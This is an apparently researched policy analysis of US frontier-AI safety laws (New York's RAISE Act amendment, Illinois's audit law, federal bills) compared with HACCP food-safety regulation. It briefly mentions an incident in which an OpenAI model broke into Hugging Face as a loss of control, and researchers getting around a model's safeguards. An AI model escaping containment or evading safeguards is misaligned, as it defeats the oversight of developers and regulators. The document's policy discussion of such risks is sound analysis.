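New York nearly gave lawmakers a second design to compare with California's. In June 2025, three months before Newsom signed SB 53, its legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which barred large developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of serious harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, on the understanding that the legislature would replace most of it with wording from SB 53. The replacement takes effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois adopted the same structure in July 2026 and added mandatory audits.

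### From the June bill to the March amendment

A governor of New York can sign a bill as it stands in return for a second bill containing agreed changes, known as chapter amendments. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026) explains how Hochul used this tool. On December 19, 2025, she signed the June bill, and the changes became law only when she signed the amendment on March 27, 2026. The June bill was due to take effect 90 days after signing, on March 19, so going by the dates alone, its ban on unreasonably dangerous models was in force for eight days.

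The legislature had already weakened the bill before passing it. Alex Bores, its sponsor in the Assembly, had wanted developers to have a safety plan, get a third party to review it, not fire employees who flag risks, and disclose major security incidents. As introduced in March 2025, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) included a yearly independent audit and protected whistleblowers, including contractors. The text that passed in June contained neither provision, although the law firm Cooley's comparison, *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), attributes their removal to the governor's amendment. Bores's office said that state labour law already covered most of what the whistleblower section did.

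The table compares the New York State Senate's June text, which Hochul signed unchanged, with the Senate's amendment, the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

| Subject | Passed June 2025, signed December 2025 | Amendment signed March 2026 | Source of the new wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers that have spent over $100 million on computing power to train frontier models | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | California |
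| Smaller models trained to imitate a frontier model | Covered if training cost over $5 million | No separate coverage | California |
| Scale of harm | 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage | California |
| Safety document | Protections that would "appropriately reduce" the risk, and detailed test procedures | The same ten subjects as in SB 53 | California, with firmer verbs |
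| Release | Forbidden if it would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No ban | California |
| Test records | Detailed enough for others to repeat the tests | Published summaries of risk assessments and results | California |
| What counts as an incident | Includes events that show an increased risk of harm | Mostly events that have already caused death, injury or catastrophic harm | California |
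| Deadline for reporting | 72 hours | 72 hours | New York |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for repeat violations | $1 million, then $3 million | California for the first violation |

### What New York gave up

The ban on release was the largest loss in the amendment. A company whose own tests show that a model is dangerous can now release it without breaking the act, as long as its framework doesn't promise otherwise and the company describes the risk honestly. The amendment also limits the attorney general to seeking fines, while the June text would have allowed injunctions as well.

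In her approval memo, quoted by Berman and Oberfield (2025) in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She described the changes as "certain clarifications". Her objection is reasonable, since the bill never defined an unreasonable risk, and Anthropic's trouble with its own thresholds shows how hard it can be to say whether a model has crossed a line. But the changes deleted the vague duty instead of clarifying it. The legislature could have tied the ban to each developer's own thresholds. Bores described the ban in similar terms in *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry's race to the bottom*, where he said companies would have to hold back models that their own tests found too dangerous.

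The removal of the requirement to keep test records attracted less attention, but it matters more for learning. Developers would have had to keep details of their tests and results for as long as a model was in use, plus five years, so that third parties could repeat the procedure. These records would have made it easier to compare companies that each run their own tests, and summaries are much less useful for this.

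The narrower definition of an incident has a similar drawback. The June text covered a model acting on its own without a user's request, or a critical failure of technical controls, if the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 would probably have qualified. The amended act, like California's, counts a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury, or if the harm is catastrophic. New York requires faster reports than California does, but it may never receive one about an incident like the Hugging Face break-in.

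### What the sponsors won back

Hochul's first proposal was more drastic than the final law. Lapowsky reported in *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act* that Hochul had replaced the whole bill with SB 53, with minimal changes. People who had read the proposal said it went beyond what Tech:NYC, New York's technology lobby, had been asking for. One of them complained that a law always meant as a floor would "suddenly become the ceiling".

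Bores and the Senate sponsor, Andrew Gounardes, then negotiated some of their provisions back in. City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) lists the main ones. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, rather than 15 days, starting when they reasonably believe one has occurred. A framework must describe "in detail" how the company "handles" each subject, whereas California requires it to describe only how the company "approaches" each one. The New York wording partly restores language that California's legislature had dropped after trade groups objected.

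The most consequential addition is a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks' and insurers' cybersecurity. The office will receive incident reports and confidential summaries of the risks from models that companies use internally. Companies must send these summaries at least every three months unless the office agrees to a longer interval. The office can also make rules, including additional reporting requirements, a power that California's act doesn't give its agencies. It might require reports of near misses that fall outside the statutory definition of an incident, though a developer could argue in court that the legislature deliberately left them out.

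Large developers will fund the office through fees. They must also file a disclosure statement every two years listing their contact details and owners. A privately held company must name everyone who has held a stake of at least 5 percent in the past five years, while a publicly traded company must name only holders of at least 50 percent. No large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current statement, and the penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day. The state can't judge a model's safety from who owns its developer, so the fees may be more useful than the disclosures, because they give the office money for staff.

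### A copy of California's copy

Hochul said the law "builds on California's recently adopted framework" and creates a "unified benchmark" (Andrews, *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*). Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026) found in *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California* that the amended act copies SB 53 in many places, including most of the legislative findings.

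New York's legislature even took its description of company practice from California, repeating the finding that publishing safety frameworks was already an industry best practice but that some developers disclosed too little.

The June bill instead resembles SB 1047, the Californian bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, in its ban on unreasonable risk, its $100 million threshold and its compulsory safety protocol. The version introduced in March 2025 was even closer, setting fines at 5 percent of the cost of the computing power for a first violation and 15 percent for later ones, half of SB 1047's 10 and 30 percent. New York seems to have started with SB 1047 as its model and later switched to the law that California enacted.

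The sponsors appealed to company practice mainly to show that their bill was workable. When it passed the State Senate, Gounardes pointed out that many major developers had already promised to create safety plans, and said the law would remove the incentive to cut corners (Gounardes, *Sen. Gounardes' AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate*, 2025). In August, the two sponsors cited the companies that had signed the EU's Code of Practice as proof that developers could operate under such rules, though the companies had signed only about three weeks earlier (New York State Senate, *Europe's New AI Rules Make Clear—the RAISE Act is Feasible and Necessary*, 2025).

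Bores came closer to arguing from experience when he wrote about cybersecurity rules. New York imposed cybersecurity requirements on financial companies in 2017 and extended data security duties to other businesses in 2019. He argued that the state had since won settlements from companies that broke the rules, and that financial firms had not left Wall Street. He concluded that companies know their own best practices better than regulators do, but that somebody has to enforce them. His conclusion about enforcement is plausible, but it doesn't help a legislature choose between a ban on release and a duty to publish.

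Hochul also could not have learned much from SB 53 itself, because it had not yet taken effect when she proposed copying it in early December 2025. Phillips-Robins and Singer think she probably chose it because it was less exposed to attack from the industry. OpenAI, Anthropic and Tech:NYC all welcomed the result, and companies save money when two large states ask for the same document. But New York no longer tests whether a stricter rule would have been workable.

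### Illinois adds auditors

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, on July 6, 2026. (The law firm Latham & Watkins gives the date as July 7.) Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as the third state law to follow the "same core regulatory template", with definitions and thresholds that closely track those of California and New York. The act also strengthens internal whistleblower channels and stops cities and counties from regulating AI.

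Illinois added a requirement that large developers hire an independent third party each year to audit their compliance, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The auditor checks whether a company has done what the law and its own framework require, so a company with an undemanding framework can pass while its model remains dangerous. This is narrower than an inspection of the models themselves, which the Washington Examiner's headline *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* suggests.

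New York's abandoned audit clause shows what such work can involve. The auditor would have seen unredacted documents, assessed the company's internal controls and the steps it took to comply, listed any violations, and signed the report, which the company would then have published with redactions. The original bill also required protocols clear enough for an outsider to tell whether the company had followed them. Without such a requirement, an auditor has little to check when a company promises "appropriate" testing.

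The Illinois law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but its audit requirement starts a year later, as Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes. The requirement to have a framework also starts then, according to Wilson Sonsini (2026). The audits will still begin two years earlier than those California's legislature considered and dropped. The audit requirement will soon show whether qualified auditors are as scarce as industry commenters warned in California. The maximum fines match New York's, at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

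### Bills elsewhere and a different kind of verifier

By February 2026, legislators in Michigan and Utah had introduced transparency bills that overlap with SB 53, according to Phillips-Robins and Singer. Massachusetts has also had a bill with a similar structure. None of these three states had enacted such a law by October, when AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) listed only California, New York and Illinois as having done so.

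Virginia and Connecticut have taken up another idea, independent verification organisations, which are private bodies that the state vouches for as competent to check AI systems. Unlike an auditor who checks a company's compliance with its own framework, a verifier could hold a system to a standard its developer didn't write. But verifiers might compete for customers by being lenient, so the model depends on how well a state supervises them.

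### What the differences can teach, and when

The laws in California, New York and Illinois differ on audits, deadlines and the regulator's powers, but they don't work well as an experiment because the same few companies have to obey all three. Once Illinois requires a developer to hire an auditor, that developer has been audited wherever it does business, so no unaudited group of large developers remains for comparison. Companies just below the $500 million revenue line could in theory serve as a comparison group, but there are too few frontier developers to learn much this way.

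Comparisons over time are more promising. Large developers will have reported on their own compliance under California's act for two years before the first Illinois audits begin in 2028. If auditors find violations that the companies missed or left out, lawmakers will know that self-reporting was inadequate. If auditors find almost none, the frameworks may be sound, or they may be too vague for anyone to violate. Lawmakers could tell which only by reading the audits themselves.

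The states' different reporting deadlines allow a quicker test. From January 2027, developers must report a serious incident that meets both states' definitions to New York within 72 hours and to California within 15 days. Officials who saw both reports could check whether the earlier one was accurate enough to act on. New York's office may share its reports with other government bodies, but the reports are exempt from public disclosure, so outsiders will have to rely on what officials publish.

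Someone also has to compare the reports that companies send in, but Phillips-Robins and Singer note that neither California's law nor New York's includes a method for analysing them. New York's office is best placed to develop one because it has its own funding and can make rules. Its first annual report, due in January 2028, must include anonymised information on incidents and any changes to the act that the office recommends.

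## Federal guidance and bills in the United States

By December 4, 2026, three states had laws on frontier AI, but Congress had not passed any. Its members could draw on sources including company frameworks, the European Code, the state laws and two drafts of federal guidance. The bills they wrote in the summer of 2026 would mostly extend the states' disclosure rules to the whole country. Two bills from December would give the government much more power to decide which models are safe enough to release.

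### Guidance that nobody had to follow

The federal government's first detailed advice to frontier developers was *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), from the U.S. AI Safety Institute, an office within NIST, the federal standards agency. "Dual-use" means that a model can be used for both harmful and useful purposes. The July draft of these voluntary guidelines asked developers to anticipate misuse, measure the risk, protect model weights from theft and manage the risk before deployment, steps that company frameworks already included. But it dealt only with people misusing a model, whereas Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also planned for models that act on their own.

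The institute released a second draft on January 15, 2025. It added appendices on chemical and biological misuse and on cyberattacks, according to a Federal Register notice reproduced by FR Tracker. This brought the guidelines closer to the company frameworks, which also treat each kind of weapon separately.

It is hard to tell how much of the revision came from companies. SIIA, a trade association for software and information companies, had objected that the first draft treated all dual-use models alike. It also asked the institute to label practices "aspirational" where no technical guidance existed for carrying them out. The AI Alliance, another group that commented, says NIST adopted many of its recommendations. But *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025), from the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, also reports changes in line with the group's earlier feedback, such as more detail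 on timelines and wider guidance for companies along the AI supply chain. NIST (2025) said only that input from various stakeholders had "meaningfully strengthened" the text. The guide was still a draft that August, according to an update to *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (Werner, 2024).

The institute could also test models itself. In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI each signed an agreement giving the institute's staff access to major new models before and after release. The Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. Under the voluntary frameworks, each company picks its own tests. The agreements partly make up for this weakness because they let one team examine several companies' models by the same methods. However, they depend on the companies' consent and give CAISI no power to delay a release.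 In June 2026 a House committee advanced a bill to establish the center in law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

President Trump added another voluntary route that month through an executive order. The order asks developers to submit frontier models for a 30-day review, according to *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Bloomberg Government op-ed by two sponsors of the first House bill. The order also explicitly rules out compulsory licensing before release, according to *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026).

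Officials soon went further than the order. Mills reports that in the same month the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed export licences for its Mythos and Fable models, after researchers found ways around the models' safeguards. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that by December a White House task force had given frontier developers until the end of the year to hire outside safety auditors. Congress was still debating whether to require such audits.

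### The bills side by side

| Proposal (all 2026) | Who sets the safety standard | Who checks | Can the government block a model? | Does stronger state law survive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act, discussion draft, June | The developer, above minimums set by the Commerce Department | Licensed verifiers | Injunctions against companies that break the rules | Not on model development, for three years |
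| FRONTIER Act, introduced in July | The developer, above government minimums; verifiers judge whether the largest developers do enough | Auditors, plus licensed verifiers for the largest developers | Yes, temporarily, if a catastrophic risk is imminent | Not on transparency, audits or incident reports |
| FRONTIER Act, Trahan's revision | The developer; no binding federal safety standards | Independent verifiers | Yes | Yes |
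| MONITOR Act, introduced in December | A regulator in the Commerce Department | Independent verifiers | Yes; every advanced model needs approval before release | Yes |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft, December | The government | Government evaluators inside the companies | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic's draft, published in October | The bill lists the risks that justify blocking a model | Registered evaluators | Yes, by showing a court that a listed risk is imminent | Only in part |

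### The Great American AI Act draft

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had tried for months to find a Democrat who would support a bill overriding state AI laws, according to the Institute for Law & AI. Lori Trahan of Massachusetts agreed, and wrote that the announcement of the Anthropic model Mythos's hacking abilities had motivated her. Anthropic had hoped that its test results would prompt lawmakers to act, and these did, though they concerned cybersecurity, for which its policy has no separate threshold.

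Obernolte and Trahan released their discussion draft in early June. It would have raised the leading state laws "to nationwide standards", according to *Frequently Asked Questions* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). It would have required large developers to publish and follow plans for catastrophic risks, report incidents and submit to audits. The draft applied to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, the same threshold as in the California and New York laws.

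The bill would have given licensed private verifiers a new duty. Besides checking compliance, as in Illinois, they would have had to "ensure the adequacy of the framework", according to a bill summary quoted by Cybersecurity Dive. A company could therefore have failed an audit because its framework was undemanding.

In return, the draft would have barred states for three years from enforcing laws specifically about developing AI models. *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet*, a supportive blog post, notes that states would have kept their laws on how people use AI, such as those on deepfakes, but that the bar covered all models, not just frontier ones. A state could therefore have lost a protection that the draft did not replace with a federal one. The draft drew opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing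 the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

### What the FRONTIER Act inherited

On July 23, the sponsors introduced a narrower bill, H.R. 9925, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It would require a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework, the same wording as California's SB 53. All nine subjects the framework must cover have counterparts among California's ten, most of which came from company practice. The nine include capability thresholds, protection of model weights, outside assessment and internal governance. The bill has no separate item for safeguards, although its definition of a framework includes measures to "mitigate" risk. As in SB 53, a company that materially changes its framework would have to publish a justification within 30 days.

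The duties depend on a company's size. All developers that train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations must publish transparency reports and report serious incidents. Those with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years must also have a framework and an annual audit. The strictest duties start at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending and would cover about five companies, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*.

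The post's author had an interest in the change, having criticised the June draft for exempting well-funded laboratories that sell nothing. The new bill only partly fixes this. A laboratory with billions to spend but no revenue would have to file reports, but it wouldn't need a framework or an audit. The bill also lets officials raise the size and computing thresholds but not lower them, so they couldn't respond if developers learned to train equally dangerous models with less computing power.

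Two provisions go beyond the state laws. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have to set minimum requirements for frameworks within 180 days of enactment, and would then review them every year. The Under Secretary could, for example, require the threshold for biological weapons that xAI's framework lacks. The definition of a critical safety incident also covers any loss of control over a model, even if it harms no one, so it would probably have included OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face.

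In August, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported that the break-in had led Representative Suhas Subramanyam, one of the sponsors, to want to add rules on containing models during testing. In the history of these laws, lawmakers have rarely tried to change a bill because a company's controls failed.

### Verifiers and emergency orders

The largest developers would also have to hire a licensed independent verification organisation to judge whether their safeguards were good enough. To get a licence, the organisation would submit its proposed tests and measures, and the Under Secretary would have to find every part of the plan adequate. The organisation would have a reason to be strict, because it could lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had spotted the problem and recommended a remedy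 that the developer failed to carry out. It could also lose it if new technology made its methods obsolete.

The bill judges whether a model is good enough by comparing its expected benefits with its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of both. This partly addresses Campos's complaint about missing probabilities, but it sets no upper limit on the risk. If a model has a 1 percent chance of causing $100 billion in damage, the expected damage is $1 billion, and a developer could argue that the model passes if its users gain more than that. A verifier could give a catastrophe extra weight, because the bill prescribes no formula. But the standard could loosen as models become more useful, unlike the US nuclear regulator's limit on the chance of core damage, which doesn't depend on how valuable a reactor's electricity is.

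A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Secretary could then suspend a model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90. The Secretary would need a new finding to renew the final order, and would have to justify the restriction if the developer asked for a hearing. Breaking an order could cost $10 million per violation per day.

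Most company frameworks included conditions for halting development, but California's law left them out. The FRONTIER Act restores them as a government power, which removes the conflict of interest that Karnofsky described. But its burden of proof is a serious weakness, because a Secretary might not be able to call a catastrophe imminent if the evidence were as ambiguous as Anthropic's was in biology.

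The July bill would also have barred states from imposing their own transparency, auditing and incident-reporting requirements for catastrophic risks. Trahan's office named the laws of California, New York and Illinois as examples of the clause's targets. Even a supporter quoted by Capitol Releases wanted state laws to stay in force until the federal replacements were ready. The worry was reasonable because developers would have had up to a year after enactment to publish their frameworks.

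Trahan has since revised the bill so that stronger state laws would remain in force. The revised version sets no binding federal safety standards, and Hashim and colleagues call it the least prescriptive of the three main bills now before Congress. Obernolte has not formally joined it, though Trahan says they are still talking. By dropping the clause that had brought Obernolte to the negotiations, Trahan may have lost Republican support, at least for now.

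### The demand for government standards

The Senate was working on its own bill in September, and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators from both parties might introduce it within days. According to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, the draft would have imposed a legal duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, but it would also have overridden state AI laws.

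On September 16, twenty organisations and five individuals wrote to the Senate's leaders, asking that any law "empower the government, not AI companies" to set binding safety standards (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). They also asked for compulsory independent evaluation of models before internal use or release, and a federal minimum that states could exceed. They accepted that voluntary agreements had made AI development more visible, but argued that this wasn't enough without binding standards. They cited the summer's incidents with AI agents and the accounts of several whistleblowers as evidence.

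The two most important signatures are those of the Secure AI Project, which co-sponsored SB 53, and Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act. Both laws leave most safety decisions to the developer, but within a year of their signing, both signatories were asking Congress to take those decisions away from developers. This weakens the fear that people who accept a modest law will stop asking for more. It doesn't prove that disclosure laws failed, since both signatories had wanted stronger laws from the start.

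The letter doesn't say what the standards should be. Stiffler (2026), in *Sen. Maria Cantwell outlines six-point plan to regulate frontier AI*, describes a plan with similar aims that includes continuous independent testing. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) is more specific, proposing that NIST, the Energy Department's laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies define hazard levels, each with its own required safeguards, within six months. Anthropic's AI Safety Levels had the same structure in 2023, but the proposal didn't necessarily copy them, because both are modelled on biosafety levels.

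### The MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. The bill would bar developers from releasing an advanced model without government approval. Independent verification organisations would carry out the checks, as in the FRONTIER Act. In September, Schiff wrote in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) that independent monitors inside AI companies were one of the most promising suggestions.

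The idea of licensing powerful models came from outside the safety frameworks. OpenAI openly advocated it in 2023, as CSIS recalls. An earlier Senate bill by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have made developers submit their most powerful models to the Energy Department for testing before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Licensing puts the burden of proof on the developer, and the damage from delaying harmless models would depend heavily on how quickly the regulator worked. Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does, despite its June order.

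The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline in November and a discussion draft on December 2. The outline would require the familiar safety frameworks and incident reports, but models would also have to meet government standards. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before internal use as well as before release. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against outsiders. Jacobs calls the bill "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). Maloy, the only Republican among the three, also wanted to leave Utah room to set its own safeguards.

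CAISI could also require companies to keep within "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", limit what they put into developing new models, or maintain set levels of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that it could in effect ban fully automated AI research. No company framework limits the rate of growth in capabilities, though Amodei asked for legislation on this in November. Such a limit would be difficult to enforce, as Anthropic's trouble with its own threshold for the rate of AI progress suggests. CAISI could measure a company's use of computing power much more easily, but a limit on computing power wouldn't cover progress that comes from better algorithms.

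### Anthropic's draft and the case for existing practice

Anthropic had been circulating its own bill, which Politico published on October 16. Under the bill, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) notes that the wording mirrors California's law. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department but wouldn't need a licence, and developers could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the result.

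Anthropic said the bill contained "sensible policies" that it had been advocating since June. Safety advocates were furious. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is under current law. The government would have to convince a court that the risk was imminent, which would be at least as hard as justifying an emergency order under the FRONTIER Act. The bill would also have overridden some state laws. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, Anthropic said the wording of this provision was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

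Two reasons for building on company practice are better than the case made in Anthropic's bill. Developers can comply quickly with rules that resemble what they already do, and a government that requires a test nobody knows how to run will get paperwork instead of safety. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) similarly argues that the most important requirements in OpenAI's proposal for a federal framework, including evaluations of severe risks, comparable reports and third-party audits, rely on methods that don't yet exist. SIIA had said much the same of NIST's draft two years earlier.

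This finding is a problem for the testbed argument, because the voluntary period was supposed to produce those methods. It also doesn't settle who should set the standard. If nobody can yet measure a risk well, a developer's threshold is as much a guess as a regulator's, but the developer profits if the guess is too lenient. The lack of methods is a reason to make technical rules easy to change and to place government testers inside the companies, where they can develop the methods themselves. It does less to justify letting companies decide whether to release their own models.

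None of these proposals was law on December 4. H.R. 9925 went to two House committees on the day its sponsors introduced it (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026), and Subramanyam was still pushing for a committee vote a month later. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the eleven had reached the House floor by mid-September. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and sponsors must then reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed. The SAFE AI Act would give the Secretary of Commerce emergency powers almost at once, but most of its other measures would start after 18 months. Even if Congress passed the act in January, those measures would start in July 2028, six months after Illinois's audit requirement takes effect.

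## Food safety: how a company method became law

None of the American laws on frontier AI has been in force for a full year, so nobody can yet say whether they have made models safer. Food law has a much longer record. Hazard analysis and critical control points (HACCP) is a method that keeps food safe by controlling the production steps where it could become dangerous, instead of relying on tests of the finished product. The American food company Pillsbury developed it for astronauts' meals. US regulators applied it to canned food in 1973, to seafood in 1995 and to meat and poultry in 1996, and in 2011 Congress extended a very similar method to most other food.

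### From space food to canned soup

Pillsbury joined the space programme in 1959 to make cube-shaped foods that wouldn't crumble in zero gravity. Paul Lachance of NASA set strict limits on bacteria in the food. Lachance, Pillsbury microbiologist Howard Bauman and scientists at the US Army's laboratories in Natick, Massachusetts, soon found that testing couldn't guarantee the food met those limits. Stier and Sperber (2009) write in *Happy 50th Birthday to HACCP* that manufacturers had to test so much food that little was left to eat. If one package in 1,000 is contaminated, a tester has to open about 3,000 for a 95 percent chance of finding a bad one.

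The solution came from engineering. NASA already required contractors to identify critical points where a failure could endanger a mission, and the Army analysed its weapons in a similar way. NASA's *How the Moon Landing Led to Safer Food for Everyone* lists the three principles that Lachance and Bauman derived for food: look for the points where a hazard could enter, work out how to control it at each one, and measure there frequently. NASA also required meticulous records.

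Bauman then brought the method to Pillsbury's ordinary products, where the company had a problem with glass in farina, a cereal often fed to infants. Experience with these products led Pillsbury to add two more principles, that each control point needs a limit and that staff need instructions for what to do when a product falls outside it. Advocates of the testbed argument hope AI companies will similarly improve their frameworks through experience. Sperber's account partly describes his own work, since Pillsbury hired him in 1972 to carry out its first hazard analyses for consumer products, but the two principles are still in use.

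Pillsbury presented HACCP at a national conference in 1971, to little immediate effect. That summer two people died of botulism from canned soup, and the canners' trade association petitioned the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for regulations. The FDA asked Pillsbury to train its inspectors. The course, held in September 1972, consisted of 11 days in a classroom and 10 days evaluating canning plants. The FDA published its canned-food rules the following year. Pillsbury also wrote a text on the method under an FDA contract (cited in Bauman 1992, *Introduction to HACCP*). Voluntary practice had produced the kind of experienced people METR hoped for in AI, although the FDA was learning the method from a company in the industry it regulated.

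### A plan for beef patties

The method now has seven principles. NACMCF, a federal advisory committee of government, industry and academic experts, set them out in *HACCP Principles & Application Guidelines* (1997), using frozen cooked beef patties as an example.

The factory's team starts by listing hazards. Raw beef can carry *Salmonella* and dangerous strains of *E. coli*, and undercooked ground beef has caused outbreaks. Next the team identifies cooking as a critical control point, a step at which the factory can remove the hazard or reduce it to an acceptable level.

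The team then sets a critical limit, the value that separates safe from unsafe operation. To set it, the team needs to know how many bacteria the raw patties probably contain, how well those bacteria resist heat, and which part of a patty heats most slowly. In the example, the team concludes that every patty needs the equivalent of 155°F (68°C) for 16 seconds. One factory might achieve this by controlling the oven's temperature and humidity, the speed of the belt, and the thickness and composition of the patties. Another might measure the temperature inside the patties as they leave the oven.

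Monitoring shows whether the factory is meeting the limit, and it should be continuous where possible. If the oven runs too cold, staff hold back the affected patties, decide what to do with them, find and fix the cause, and record what they did. The plan names who is responsible for this. Verification checks whether staff follow the plan and whether the plan would work if they did. A supervisor might check the monitoring once a shift, while an independent expert reviews the whole system once a year. Scientific studies must support the cooking time and temperature, and measurements in the factory must confirm that each patty receives them.

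A HACCP plan resembles an if-then commitment, because if the oven misses its critical limit, the patties don't leave the factory. The main difference is that the critical limit is based on measured kill rates. Microbiologists heat bacteria at a fixed temperature and count the survivors. They call the time needed to kill 90 percent one D, so a "5D" process leaves one bacterium in 100,000 alive. According to the National Academies' *Scientific Criteria to Ensure Safe Food*, federal rules require a 6.5D reduction in *Salmonella* for products such as roast beef, and 7D for cooked poultry. If each piece of meat starts with 1,000 *Salmonella* bacteria, a 5D process leaves a survivor in about one piece in 100, and a 6.5D process in about one in 3,200.

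AI developers have nothing comparable. A company can measure what share of known jailbreaks its filter stops, but attackers change their methods when one fails, so the figure may be out of date next month. No one has measured the test score at which a model becomes dangerous when a novice uses it, and Anthropic's laboratory trial didn't settle the question.

Food limits involve judgment too. The National Academies complained that the document behind the 6.5D and 7D standards didn't make clear whether its data and assumptions were valid, and that its contamination figures predated the 1996 meat rule. Scientists had measured how quickly heat kills *Salmonella*, but officials had to decide how much to plan for. Critics could still identify the doubtful assumption and calculate what a different one would imply, which they can't do with a promise to reduce risk to an "acceptable" level.

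### The meat rule of 1996

For about 20 years, federal law required only canners to use the method. In 1985 a National Academies report recommended it for all food protection programmes. In 1993 undercooked hamburgers from Jack in the Box restaurants killed four children and sickened 732 other people, according to the National Law Review. The meat and poultry industries themselves lobbied for regulation to win back consumers' confidence, according to NASA's history.

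The Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS), which inspects meat for the US Department of Agriculture (USDA), issued its rule in July 1996. *Pathogen Reduction; Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Point (HACCP) Systems* (1996) estimated that bacteria in meat and poultry caused as many as 5 million illnesses and 4,000 deaths a year. Inspectors had been approving factories' blueprints and equipment, but there was generally no standard for harmful bacteria in raw meat.

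The rule had four parts. Plants had to write and follow sanitation procedures and adopt a HACCP plan. Slaughterhouses also had to test carcasses for ordinary *E. coli*, a sign of contamination with faeces. Finally, FSIS would itself test for *Salmonella*, and plants that slaughtered animals or ground raw meat had to stay within a limit for each product. The National Academies list the limits:

| Product | Highest acceptable share with *Salmonella* | Samples in a set | Positive samples allowed |
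|---|---|---|---|
| Steers and heifers | 1.0% | 82 | 1 |
| Ground beef | 7.5% | 53 | 5 |
| Hogs | 8.7% | 55 | 6 |
| Broiler chickens | 20.0% | 51 | 12 |
| Ground turkey | 49.9% | 53 | 29 |

FSIS based these limits on the average contamination it had found in national surveys, so they reflect what the industry was already achieving rather than a safe level of contamination. The limits also allow for chance in sampling. If 7.5 percent of a plant's ground beef carries *Salmonella*, the plant has about an 80 percent chance of passing a set of samples. Its chance of failing three sets in a row, after which FSIS could withdraw its inspectors, is less than 1 percent.

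FSIS had also proposed making every slaughterhouse treat carcasses to kill bacteria. Commenters objected that under HACCP a plant should choose its own controls, and that the treatment was unnecessary if the plant had to meet the *Salmonella* limit anyway. The agency agreed and dropped the requirement. It wrote that neither a company plan nor a government limit "is sufficient by itself". California and New York require only plans from AI companies.

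### Contamination, illness and cost

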